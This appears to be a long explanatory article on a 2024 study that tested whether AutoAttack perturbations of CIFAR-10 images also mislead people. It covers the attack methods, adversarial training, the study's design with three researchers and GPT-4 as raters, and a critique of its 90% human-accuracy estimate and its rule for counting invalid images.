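# Whether adversarial perturbations that fool neural networks also fool people on CIFAR-10 when viewing time is unlimited

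## CIFAR-10, adversarial attacks and the assumption that people are immune

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that assigns each image one name from a fixed list. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too faint for most people to see can turn a network's correct answer into a confident error. These errors are usually blamed entirely on the network, on the assumption that a person would still name the altered image correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated that people, too, give the expected answer on only about 90% of attacked images. The meaning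 of this figure depends on the images, the attack and the scoring rule, all of which are older than the study.

### The images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10 from photographs on the web. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has the other 10,000, with exactly 1,000 from each class. The classes do not overlap. "Truck" covers only big trucks, for instance, and neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickup trucks. Paid students sorted the images, with instructions to keep an image only if the class name was a likely answer to the question of what the picture shows. An image's original label is the class that the dataset assigns to it.

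Each CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so an image has 3,072 numbers. A horse that fills half the width of the image is 16 pixels long, and its head may be four or five.

CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a much larger collection, and *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, justified that collection's 32 by 32 colour format with experiments on human viewers. Six participants sorted 585 colour images into 15 kinds of scene at several resolutions. At 32 by 32 they got more than 80% right, only 7% below their score at 256 by 256, but their accuracy fell quickly at lower resolutions. In a separate task, with images shrunk to 32 pixels on the shorter side, participants missed about 10% of the cars. The smallest objects that viewers recognised correctly were unidentifiable when cut out of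 their scenes, so viewers must have been relying almost entirely on context. The paper concluded that 32 by 32 in colour is "the minimum viable size for recognition tasks". CIFAR-10 images are therefore close to the smallest that people can recognise, and a viewer who loses a few decisive pixels has little other information to use.

### The budget of 8/255

If an attack could change an image without limit, it could trivially succeed by pasting in a different picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. On CIFAR-10 this is usually 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel value.

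If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 4, the attack may move red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208, and blue from 0 to 12, since no value can fall below zero. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and few people would notice it on a single pixel. But the same limit applies to all 3,072 values at once, and each can move independently. The norm doesn't depend on how many values move or whether the changes form an edge or a texture, so random speckle and the faint outline of an ear can have the same norm.

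### How the attacks work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small perturbations can fool a network. They started with a linear classifier, which multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and each of n inputs moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε at 8/255, the increase is about 96m, as much as changing 96 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

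Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea in one step. It uses the gradient of the network's loss, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the original label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the step as choosing a direction for each pixel and then shifting all pixels at once, and stresses that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

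Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool, in this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the attacked image after t steps, y the original label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its boundary.

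For the red value of 120, the attack begins at a random point within the budget, say 123. If the gradient points towards more red, steps of 2 raise the value to 125, then 127, then 129. Because 129 is nine levels from the original, projection returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image have meanwhile reversed the gradient for this value, the next step lowers it to 126. The attack adjusts every other value in the image in the same way at the same time.

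Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

That proved too optimistic, at least for judging a wide range of defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness figures to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. A poorly chosen step size leaves the search stuck at a mediocre point. With cross-entropy, when a network gives the original label a probability very close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress, however fragile the network may be. On one CIFAR-10 network, dividing the final scores by a constant was enough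 to make the attack work again, although this doesn't change any of the network's answers.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point found so far. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled, and targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change the answer for, and an image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from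 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%.

These attacks all search for images that the network misclassifies. Their formulas have no term for what a person would see, and the perturbation budget is the only proxy for human perception.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

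The same attack can serve as a training method. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the network on the results. This produces a robust network, whose answers change less often under small perturbations. A network trained without this procedure is called a standard network.

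Mądry and colleagues trained their network on attacks of seven steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues kept this basic method but used ten steps of 2/255 and added a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on attacked and unaltered images. Their largest training run used 300 million synthetic images.

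Throughout this process, the attacked image keeps the label of the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they compared adversarial training to asking for labels on new points, except that a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. If the copied label is wrong, the network learns the wrong answer.

The 45.8% figure is a robust accuracy, the share of test images still given their original label after an attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) defines robust accuracy more strictly, requiring the network to be right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Attacks therefore give an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the network on a few more images.

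RobustBench is a public leaderboard that makes these bounds comparable. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks, with the CIFAR-10 budget fixed at 8/255 for the ℓ∞ table. Each entry lists accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy, the network's architecture, where the paper appeared and whether training used extra data. It also lists the result of any outside attack that lowers the score further than AutoAttack did. The maintainers exclude networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or an internal optimisation loop, because these features tend to hinder the attack without making the network more robust. By 2024 the best CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of about 71%.

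### Why the original label seemed safe

Scoring a network against the original label is fair only if the attacked image still shows that class. Croce and colleagues assume that it does, writing that researchers pick perturbation budgets "such that the true label should stay the same". The evaluation they describe has no step in which a person looks at the attacked images.

The assumption that people are immune had reasonable support. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary digital image discards all differences finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. Their demonstration on a larger photograph used a perturbation the size of the smallest bit. The argument is sound for changes that small, but the CIFAR-10 budget is eight times as large. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual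 similarity. They adopted the ℓ∞ limit as a natural choice and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

Measurements of how far apart the classes are also supported the assumption. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched CIFAR-10 for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Turning one image into another with a different label therefore means changing at least one value by at least 54 levels, nearly seven times the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a smallest distance of 0.27 for a sample of 10,000 images. Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the class of the nearest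 examples is both accurate and immune to perturbations up to r.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the distances are between photographs in the dataset, and an attacked image is a new picture that need not resemble any of them. The theorem labels the images around each photograph by proximity, which is the copying rule again, and people may label them differently. The ℓ∞ norm also makes the gap between classes look largest relative to the perturbation. A perturbation that uses its full allowance on all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The smallest Euclidean distance between classes in the 10,000-image sample is 3.61, only about twice as much.

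The look of attacks on standard networks probably persuaded most people that humans are immune. An attacked image of a horse, for example, generally looks like a slightly grainy image of a horse. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the most damaging perturbation for a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a human observer could not readily connect its pattern with the shape of either digit. Bartoldson and colleagues note that images made by attacking standard networks had misled people only when viewing time was short.

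The assumption that people are immune must fail once perturbations are large enough. Mądry and colleagues observed that an attack allowed to change each pixel value by more than half the range (about 128 levels) can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Changes of less than one level are harmless, but only measurements on people can settle whether changes of eight levels are safe for a 32-by-32 image.

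### Noticing, bias and a change of label

Such measurements need care, because a perturbation can affect a person without making them wrong.

A person can plainly see the speckle an attack adds and still answer "horse", so a noticeable perturbation does not by itself undermine the benchmark. Experimenters usually test whether people notice a perturbation by asking them to compare the altered image with its original, or to rate how distorted it looks. Pixel norms predict the results poorly. The behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of the norms it tested matched what people judge to be just noticeably different, and the ratings collected for *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) led to a similar conclusion. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a better match with LPIPS,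 a distance that compares the features a network extracts from two images. A limit on pixel norm therefore does not guarantee that perturbations of equal size are equally visible.

A perturbation may also bias people's choices. For example, an experimenter might show people a picture of a dog, perturbed so that a network classifies it as a cat, and ask whether it looks more like a cat or a truck. If 55 in 100 choose the cat, compared with 50 for the unaltered picture, the perturbation has influenced them, even though all 100 might have said "dog" if that had been an option.

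A change of label is a stronger effect. A person would give the unaltered image its original label, but when shown the attacked image and free to choose any of the ten classes, they choose a different one. They may not notice anything odd, because without the original for comparison, an attacked horse may look like an ordinary frog. Only this effect undermines robust accuracy as a score. If most people now see a frog, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct and marks a network wrong for giving the same answer as people.

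## People classify 2,629 attacked images without a time limit

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether attacks change the class that people see in an image. Participants looked at attacked CIFAR-10 images for as long as they liked and chose one of the ten classes for each, then classified the unaltered originals. The experiment was prompted by equations fitted to the researchers' training runs. These predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, however much computing power a developer used, which meant that either the equations were wrong or some attacked images no longer matched their labels.

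### The network and its failures

The team attacked the most robust network it had trained, a WideResNet-94-16. WideResNet is a widely used design for image classifiers, and this version has 94 layers, 16 times the width of the basic version, and 366 million weights. It was trained on 500 million examples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the same two figures.

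The network's robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 73.71%, so it misclassified 2,629 of them under attack. The team kept all 2,629, each in an attacked version and a clean one (the image before the attack). The difference between the network's clean and robust accuracy shows that AutoAttack turned 1,997 correct answers into wrong ones. The network already got the other 632 images wrong without an attack.

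These images are therefore the quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set that is hardest for this network, not a representative sample. Some are probably hard for people too, even without the perturbation. The network's accuracy on them is zero by construction, so anyone who still sees the original class in one has correctly classified an image that the network got wrong.

### Three researchers and GPT-4

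The raters were three members of the research group. They already knew CIFAR-10, and its ten classes are fairly distinct, so the team gave them only short instructions, first aloud and then at the top of a web page. They worked at home or in their offices over several days, in batches of 100 images, with each batch on its own page (27 pages in all). Each person made 5,258 judgements, one for the attacked version and one for the clean version of every image.

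Raters used a page headed "Guess the perturbed image!", with a numbered tab for each picture. Each tab first showed the attacked version. The rater chose one of the ten class names and marked their confidence as "low" if the label was very hard to work out and "higher" otherwise. The clean version appeared only after that, and the rater made the same two choices for it. The instructions set no time limit. They repeated the dataset's rules for vehicles so that raters would not be marked wrong for calling a pickup a truck.

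Raters saw the attacked version of each image first, so they could not recognise it from memory of the original. They had already seen the same scene when they judged the clean version, which may have made it a little easier to classify than it would have been alone.

Other parts of the procedure probably helped people resist the attack. People knew from the heading that someone had tampered with the picture, so they could be suspicious of odd details. After each pair, the page updated a running score for attacked and clean images, along with the share of answers that matched the network's. An attentive rater could work out from the change in the score whether the last answer had been right, and had many chances over 2,629 pairs to learn how the attack typically changed images.

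The fourth rater was a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, that accepts images. Bartoldson and colleagues added it because they had only three human raters and it could follow much the same instructions as a person. They showed it only the attacked versions of the images. In the prompt, they listed the ten classes, invited the model to reason about the picture, and asked it to finish with a class and a confidence level, using "low" only if it judged its answer unlikely to be correct.

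GPT-4's prompt did not mention an attack. In a preliminary trial on some of the images, the team used a longer prompt explaining that some pictures might have been altered and how this could change the way objects looked. GPT-4's performance rose by about 5%. The team kept the simpler prompt, partly because the human participants had not explicitly received some of these details. GPT-4 could therefore probably have scored slightly higher.

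### What the raters got right

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% (1,675) of the 2,629 attacked images. GPT-4 gave it to 44.12% (1,160). Both results are far above the 10% expected from random guessing, so the attack had left a recognisable object in most of the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that GPT-4's result does not show that it is more robust than the WideResNet, because AutoAttack optimised the perturbations to fool the WideResNet and never queried GPT-4.

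The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on their clean versions, and every rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the clean score. If they are points, average accuracy on the clean images was about 89%. If they are proportions, it was about 85%. Either way, the average rater classified between 560 and 660 fewer images correctly after the attack.

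A rater who fails to see a cat in an attacked image might also fail to see it in the original, so raters must classify both versions to show whether the attack caused the error. All three people were much less accurate on the attacked images. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because each clean image came immediately after its attacked version and a tired rater would have done worse on both.

From these answers the team estimated how people would do on the full attacked test set. The network had answered correctly on 7,371 attacked images, which the raters never saw. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get every one of these right, and added the 1,675 that the average rater had actually got right:

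$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. The human estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the unseen images and on how well three researchers represent people in general. It also describes people's performance on images designed to fool a particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it doesn't predict how people would do against an attack designed to fool humans.

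### When an image counts as invalid

An average doesn't show which images have lost their original class, and a single rater's answer isn't enough to tell, since the rater may have been careless or lucky. Bartoldson and colleagues rejected the simplest rule, which was to call an image invalid if nobody named its original class, because people who could see nothing clearly would sometimes guess correctly. Raters who marked their confidence as low were often right, which was evidence of such guessing.

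An attacked image counts as valid if at least two of its four raters (three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. All other images are invalid. Suppose the original label is "horse" and only one rater answers "horse". The image is then valid only if that rater is a person who answered with high confidence, not GPT-4 or a person with low confidence.

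Requiring two correct answers rules out most lucky guesses. If four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would be right on 34% of images, but at least two would be right on only about 5%. The rule makes an exception for a confident human because people who reported high confidence were usually correct.

By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images are valid and 727 are invalid. The invalid images are about 28% of those the raters saw and about 7% of the whole test set.

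The rule may undercount invalid images, because "higher" confidence meant only that the label was not very hard to work out. One moderately sure correct answer could keep an image valid even if the other two people saw a different animal, so some of the 1,902 valid images may be ones that most people would mislabel. The average rater made about 950 mistakes on the attacked images, well over the 727 images that the rule counted as invalid.

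The rule can also overstate the damage done by attacks, because it uses only the answers to the attacked versions. If a photograph was so poor that nobody could name its subject even when clean, its attacked version would also count as invalid, although the attack had destroyed nothing. The raters' mistakes on clean images suggest that the set contains some photographs like this.

Some of the 727 invalid images probably kept a little of their original class, enough to prompt a hesitant correct guess but not enough for agreement. Bartoldson and colleagues report human accuracy with and without the invalid images, and the two figures together imply that the average rater was right on about 83% of the valid images and 14% of the invalid ones. By definition, at most one of the three people can have been right on an invalid image, so the 14% average means that one person chose the original class,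 with low confidence, on roughly four in ten of them. Blind guessing would produce this on fewer than a quarter of such images.

### Deceptive and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues divide the invalid images into two kinds, ambiguous and deceptive. An ambiguous image shows no object clearly. The raters found that the attack had made these images look warped or hidden the object entirely, and that the clean versions were easier to interpret. In a deceptive image, people see an object from the wrong class, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network.

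Deceptive images make up 39% of the invalid ones, or about 280 images. Heavy noise alone might make an image ambiguous, but it is a weaker explanation for people agreeing on a particular wrong answer. If three people chose at random among the nine wrong classes, at least two would match the network's answer on only about 3% of images.

Random choice is a weak baseline because people and networks share some natural confusions. Both may mistake a blurred cat for a dog without any attack. A better baseline would be how often the raters and the network made the same mistake on clean images.

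Natural confusion seems a poor explanation for the examples that the team printed. Five of them illustrate the deceptive kind. The network labelled a cat as a bird, a bird as a deer, one deer as a bird, another deer as a dog, and a horse as a dog. In each case most of the human raters agreed with it. People rarely confuse birds with deer in ordinary photographs, even small ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also compared these five images with their clean versions and found the original classes much clearer in the clean ones. The attacked versions seemed to have gained features of birds, deer or dogs that were absent before. However, the team chose these pictures as illustrations, and the rest of the 280 may be less striking.

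The team also printed ten images of the ambiguous and valid kinds. The network's errors on these included classifying a dog as a frog, a bird as an airplane, and two airplanes as ships. Some of these errors confuse classes that often share a background. An airplane against a plain blue sky and a ship on a plain blue sea differ in only a small part of a 32-by-32 image.

### The horse that became a dog

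The team's best-known example is a photograph of a horse from the test set. People and networks both classify the clean version as a horse. According to the team's online *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, both classify it as a dog after AutoAttack. The attack changes no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255.

Bartoldson and colleagues also printed an intermediate version, made with the weaker ten-step PGD attack they used in training. People could see it as a horse, a dog, or a blend of the two. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) printed the three versions side by side in an article for the general public and asked readers whether the animal looked more like a horse or a dog.

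The middle picture matters for training as well as testing, because adversarial training would still label it "horse". If people can't tell which animal it is, that label is at best half right. Bartoldson and colleagues call this result preliminary, and one picture isn't enough to estimate how many of the millions of attacked training images have the same problem.

Readers can try the procedure on 25 of the attacked images in the quiz. As in the original experiment, they label the attacked version of each image before the clean one, and see the correct class only after both answers. Visitors are asked to take the quiz only once, so that familiarity with the pictures does not distort the averages it collects. The quiz also counts a moose as a deer, a rule that was missing from the researchers' own page.

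### Changes to edges, texture and colour

When Bartoldson and colleagues compared attacked images with their originals, the attack seemed to target the important parts of a picture, altering edges and textures there or discolouring those parts. One participant commented afterwards that the attack made images very confusing, either by changing their meaning or by "blurring part of the object/class into the background".

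A budget of 8 levels can do this because neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions. Suppose a horse's leg has a brightness of 110 and the grass beside it has 124. The attack can raise the leg to 117 and lower the grass to 117, which erases the boundary between them. It can erase any edge with a step of up to 16 levels. It can also draw an edge of 16 levels in a flat region, and a row of such edges could suggest an ear or the outline of a beak.

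The attack can change colour in a similar way. Raising red by 8 levels and lowering blue by 8 across a whole patch makes it slightly warmer without adding visible speckle, because every pixel in the patch shifts together. The attack can't erase stronger boundaries. If a black horse differed from the snow behind it by 150 levels, the attack could reduce the difference only to 134.

At CIFAR-10's resolution, a horse's muzzle may be only one or two pixels long, so faint edges can determine what a person sees. An attack that shortens the muzzle by one pixel and darkens another pixel where a floppy ear might be changes much of the evidence that distinguishes a horse from a dog. In a large photograph, the same changes would leave hundreds of other pixels showing the true shape of the head.

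These descriptions of edges, texture and colour come from looking at selected pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of change occurred or test which kinds misled the raters. AutoAttack only searches for changes that make the network err, so any resemblance to a bird or a dog must come from what the network has learned to treat as evidence for those classes. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore attribute the sophistication of the changes to the network's large-scale adversarial training, and call the attack algorithms naive.

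## How far the 90% figure can be trusted

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 90.46% by assuming that people would correctly name all 7,371 images they were not shown. Those images account for 81% of the correct answers in the estimate. On the 2,629 images that people saw, average accuracy was about 64%.

The 64% figure understates how accurately people would label the whole test set, because it covers only images that had already fooled the network. The 90.46% figure overstates it, because it assumes people would label the other 7,371 tiny images without a mistake, which hardly anyone could do. Neither figure shows how many of people's mistakes the attack caused.

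### Mistakes that people make without an attack

The average rater mislabelled about 954 of the attacked images, or 9.5% of the test set. Raters also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so some of these images were hard to begin with. The reported drop of 25% gives two estimates of how many mistakes the attack caused.

If it means percentage points, the average rater made 297 mistakes on the clean images and the attack added 657, or 6.6% of the 10,000 test images. If it means a quarter of the clean score, the average rater made 396 mistakes on the clean images and the attack added 558, or 5.6%. Roughly 30 to 40% of the mistakes behind the headline figure would therefore have happened without the attack.

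These are net counts. A rater will sometimes guess right on an attacked image and then get its clean version wrong, and each such case cancels out one in which the attack caused an error. The attack therefore caused somewhat more errors than the difference shows. One careless rater can't explain the drop. If the percentages are percentage points, even the least affected rater lost at least 552 correct answers.

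By the study's own rule, 727 of the attacked images (7.3%) are invalid, meaning they no longer fit their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues put the share at about 10%, and LLNL repeats this in its article for the public. But 10% is roughly the average rater's error rate, which includes mistakes on valid images. The average rater made about 626 mistakes on the invalid images and another 328 on valid ones. Deceptive images, such as the horse that became a dog, are about 2.8% of the test set.

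| Measure | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average rater's mistakes on attacked images | 954 | 9.5% |
| Invalid images | 727 | 7.3% |
| Mistakes added by the attack, if accuracy fell by 25 points | 657 | 6.6% |
| Mistakes added by the attack, if accuracy fell by a quarter | 558 | 5.6% |
| Deceptive images | about 280 | 2.8% |

Some of the "attacked" images may not have changed. The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 before the attack. As Croce and colleagues describe AutoAttack, its later attacks skip images that are already misclassified, so it may not attack an image that the network gets wrong from the start. Bartoldson and colleagues do not say what happened to these 632 images or report results for them separately. If AutoAttack left them alone, raters saw the same picture twice, and the whole drop in accuracy came from the other 1,997 images, on which accuracy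 would have fallen by about 28 or 33 points. The shares of the test set in the table would stay the same, but some of the 727 invalid images would be unaltered originals.

### Human accuracy on clean CIFAR-10

Studies of unaltered CIFAR-10 images offer a check on the assumption about the 7,371 unseen images. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked 60 students to label the test set without a time limit. Each labelled 1,000 images, so each image received six labels. The students could study as many training images as they liked beforehand and take a break after every 50 test images. Unlike the Livermore raters, they never learned whether their answers were right. They averaged 93.91% accuracy (±1.52 points). The best network in the comparison reached 96.96%.

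The students' average accuracy corresponds to 609 mistakes on the full test set. The Livermore raters made only 297 to 396 mistakes on the clean versions of their 2,629 images. If they would have made none on the rest of the clean test set, their overall accuracy would have been 96 or 97%, two or three points above the students' average. Researchers who already knew the dataset might be that accurate. If the raters were only as accurate as the students, they would have made another 213 to 312 mistakes on the images they never saw.

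The network's success on those images does not guarantee that people can name them. Ho-Phuoc found that people and networks had trouble with partly different images, some harder for people and others harder for networks. The 7,371 images probably include some that this network classifies correctly but people don't.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected a much larger set of human answers for the same photographs. Their 2,571 online workers gave 511,400 labels to the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. The researchers set no time limit but asked the workers to be quick as well as accurate. Workers took about 15 minutes on average to label 200 images, or under five seconds each. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check their attention, and the researchers dropped 14 people who missed too many.

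Peterson and colleagues built the CIFAR-10H dataset to train networks on the full range of human answers, including disagreements. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because people label its small pictures less consistently than sharp ones. CIFAR-10H could replace much of the guesswork about the Livermore estimate. Anyone with the list of 2,629 images that the raters saw could use it to compare how often people mislabel the clean versions of those images and of the 7,371 that the raters never saw. Bartoldson and colleagues did not make this comparison.

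### The estimate with mistakes on the unseen images

If people mislabel a fraction e of the 7,371 unseen images, the estimate becomes:

$$H(e) = \frac{7371\,(1-e) + 1675}{10000}$$

Each percentage point of error on the unseen images lowers the estimate by about 0.74 points, so an error rate of 1% gives 89.7%. If the raters were as accurate as the students on the whole clean test set, they would mislabel 2.9 to 4.2% of the unseen images, and the estimate would fall to between 87.3% and 88.3%. If they mislabelled the unseen images as often as the students mislabelled the whole test set, the estimate would be 86.0%, but this is too pessimistic because the images that fool the network are also harder than average for people.

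Researchers who know CIFAR-10 well may also label its images more accurately than students in Da Nang. For raters 1.52 points better than the average student, the estimate would be 88.9% to 89.9%. Human accuracy on the attacked test set is therefore more likely to be 87% to 90% than above 90%.

The attack lowers people's accuracy by 5.6 or 6.6 points, whatever the value of e, if the accuracy figures with and without the attack include the same mistakes on unseen images. Subtracting 90.46% from Ho-Phuoc's 93.91% gives a drop of only about 3.5 points, but this comparison is unsound because the 90.46% figure assumes perfect answers on three-quarters of the test set and Ho-Phuoc's does not.

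That loss could still be too low, because it rests on the assumption that an attack that failed to fool the network would not have affected people either. A perturbation can fail against the network and still blur a bird's beak for a person, so people would probably make some extra mistakes if they saw these failed attempts instead of the original photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their human figure as an upper bound, which is right for these three raters.

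### Guesses that make an image valid

The count of 727 invalid images depends on the rule that two of the four raters, or one confident person, must give the original label. Ignoring the exception for confident people, and treating the raters as independent, the chance that an image passes is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$$

Here p is each rater's chance of giving the original label. If raters see nothing and guess among all ten classes, p is 0.1 and only 5% of images pass. But people rarely have to guess among all ten, since someone looking at a blurred four-legged animal can usually rule out ship and airplane. If raters guess among three classes, 41% of images pass. If they guess between two, such as horse and dog, 69% pass.

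The rule therefore works well for images that show nothing but badly for images that show two things at once. It passes about two-thirds of coin-toss images. Real raters are not independent, since they share ideas of what a dog looks like, and if all four always made the same guess, half of the coin-toss images would pass. The exception for confident people lets more through. An attack that leaves a picture halfway between two classes has damaged the label, so the rule probably undercounts this kind of damage.

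GPT-4's answers can also lower the number of invalid images but never raise it, so without them the count would be at least 727. A correct answer from GPT-4 makes an image valid when exactly one person has given the original label with low confidence. The study's averages imply that about 300 of the 727 invalid images had exactly one such response, and GPT-4 must have been wrong on all of them. A better model that got all 300 right would cut the number of invalid images to about 420, or 4.2% of the test set, without any change in what people saw.

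The model was a preview version of GPT-4 from 2023, and far stronger ones now exist. A stronger model would not be a better fourth rater, because it might recover a class that no person can see. A newer model also does not necessarily react to attacks as people do. Fazlija (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a later version, could screen attacked images for visible tampering, in a project with more than 34,000 human ratings. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from only four of six attacks. Spotting tampering is a different task from naming the object, but adding three more people would have been safer than adding any model. GPT-4's estimate of 85.31% is also weaker evidence than the human estimate, because there are no GPT-4 answers for clean pictures to compare it with.

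### Raters who knew what they were looking at

All three people belonged to the research group. Their familiarity with CIFAR-10 probably helped them, which would make the attack look less effective than it would be on other people. But they also always knew which of the two versions had been attacked, which could have had the opposite effect, since a rater who expects a picture to be misleading may give up on it sooner. Experimenters normally prevent this by mixing altered and unaltered pictures in random order.

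Bartoldson and colleagues list the small number of raters as a limitation. The raters were three colleagues, too few to show reliably how much people in general differ on attacked images. The 2,629 images are enough to keep chance variation in each person's score to about one point on this set, or a quarter of a point on the whole test set.

The running score probably helped the raters, so first-time viewers without feedback might do worse on the attacked images. The effect of the fixed order is less certain. If a second look at the same scene raised clean accuracy by three points, about 79 of the mistakes attributed to the attack, or 0.8% of the test set, would be due to the order. A better design would show each person only one version of any photograph. The benefit of a second look may also be measurable from the existing data. If AutoAttack left the 632 images unchanged, any improvement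 between a rater's first and second answers to them must come from seeing the picture again.

The study also had no control perturbation, such as random noise of the same size or the attack's own perturbation turned upside down. Ordinary damage to the pixels could confuse people just as much, because CIFAR-10 pictures are already near the limit of what people can recognise. The results therefore don't show how much of the harm came from the attack's particular pattern and how much would come from any pattern of that strength.

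A small pilot in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) suggests why the control matters. The paper studies an attack that makes a picture unrecognisable to people while the network still classifies it correctly. Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images, with "cannot tell" as an option. Some images carried the attack and others carried random noise of the same Euclidean length, and nobody saw the same photograph at two strengths. People were right on 85% of clean images. With random noise at the two weakest settings, which required lengths of at least 1 and 2.5, they were right on 73% and 81%. The Livermore budget allows a length of up to about 1.74, which is between those two minimums.

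Random noise might therefore account for part of the Livermore drop. However, each noise percentage comes from only about twenty judgements, too few to distinguish 73% from 85%. In the same pilot, people named more of the attacked images than of the equally noisy ones at several strengths, but those differences were also within the margin of error.

The missing noise control weakens the claim that attacks on a network carry over to people, but it doesn't affect the count of invalid images. If people can no longer see a horse, "horse" is a poor answer whether an adversarial pattern or plain noise hid it. The deceptive images are the better evidence that attacks carry over, because noise would not readily lead people to the same wrong class as the network.

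### Attempts to repeat the result

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Bartoldson and colleagues invited one, put 25 attacked images in the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, and offered to share more on request. The quiz records visitors' scores, but nobody seems to have published an analysis of them.

The quiz could show whether the same pictures fool strangers, but it couldn't replace the 90% estimate. It has only 25 images, so each one counts for four percentage points of a visitor's score, and it includes none that the network got right. The introduction also shows visitors the horse that became a dog and tells them that people see the dog, so they start the quiz expecting to be fooled.

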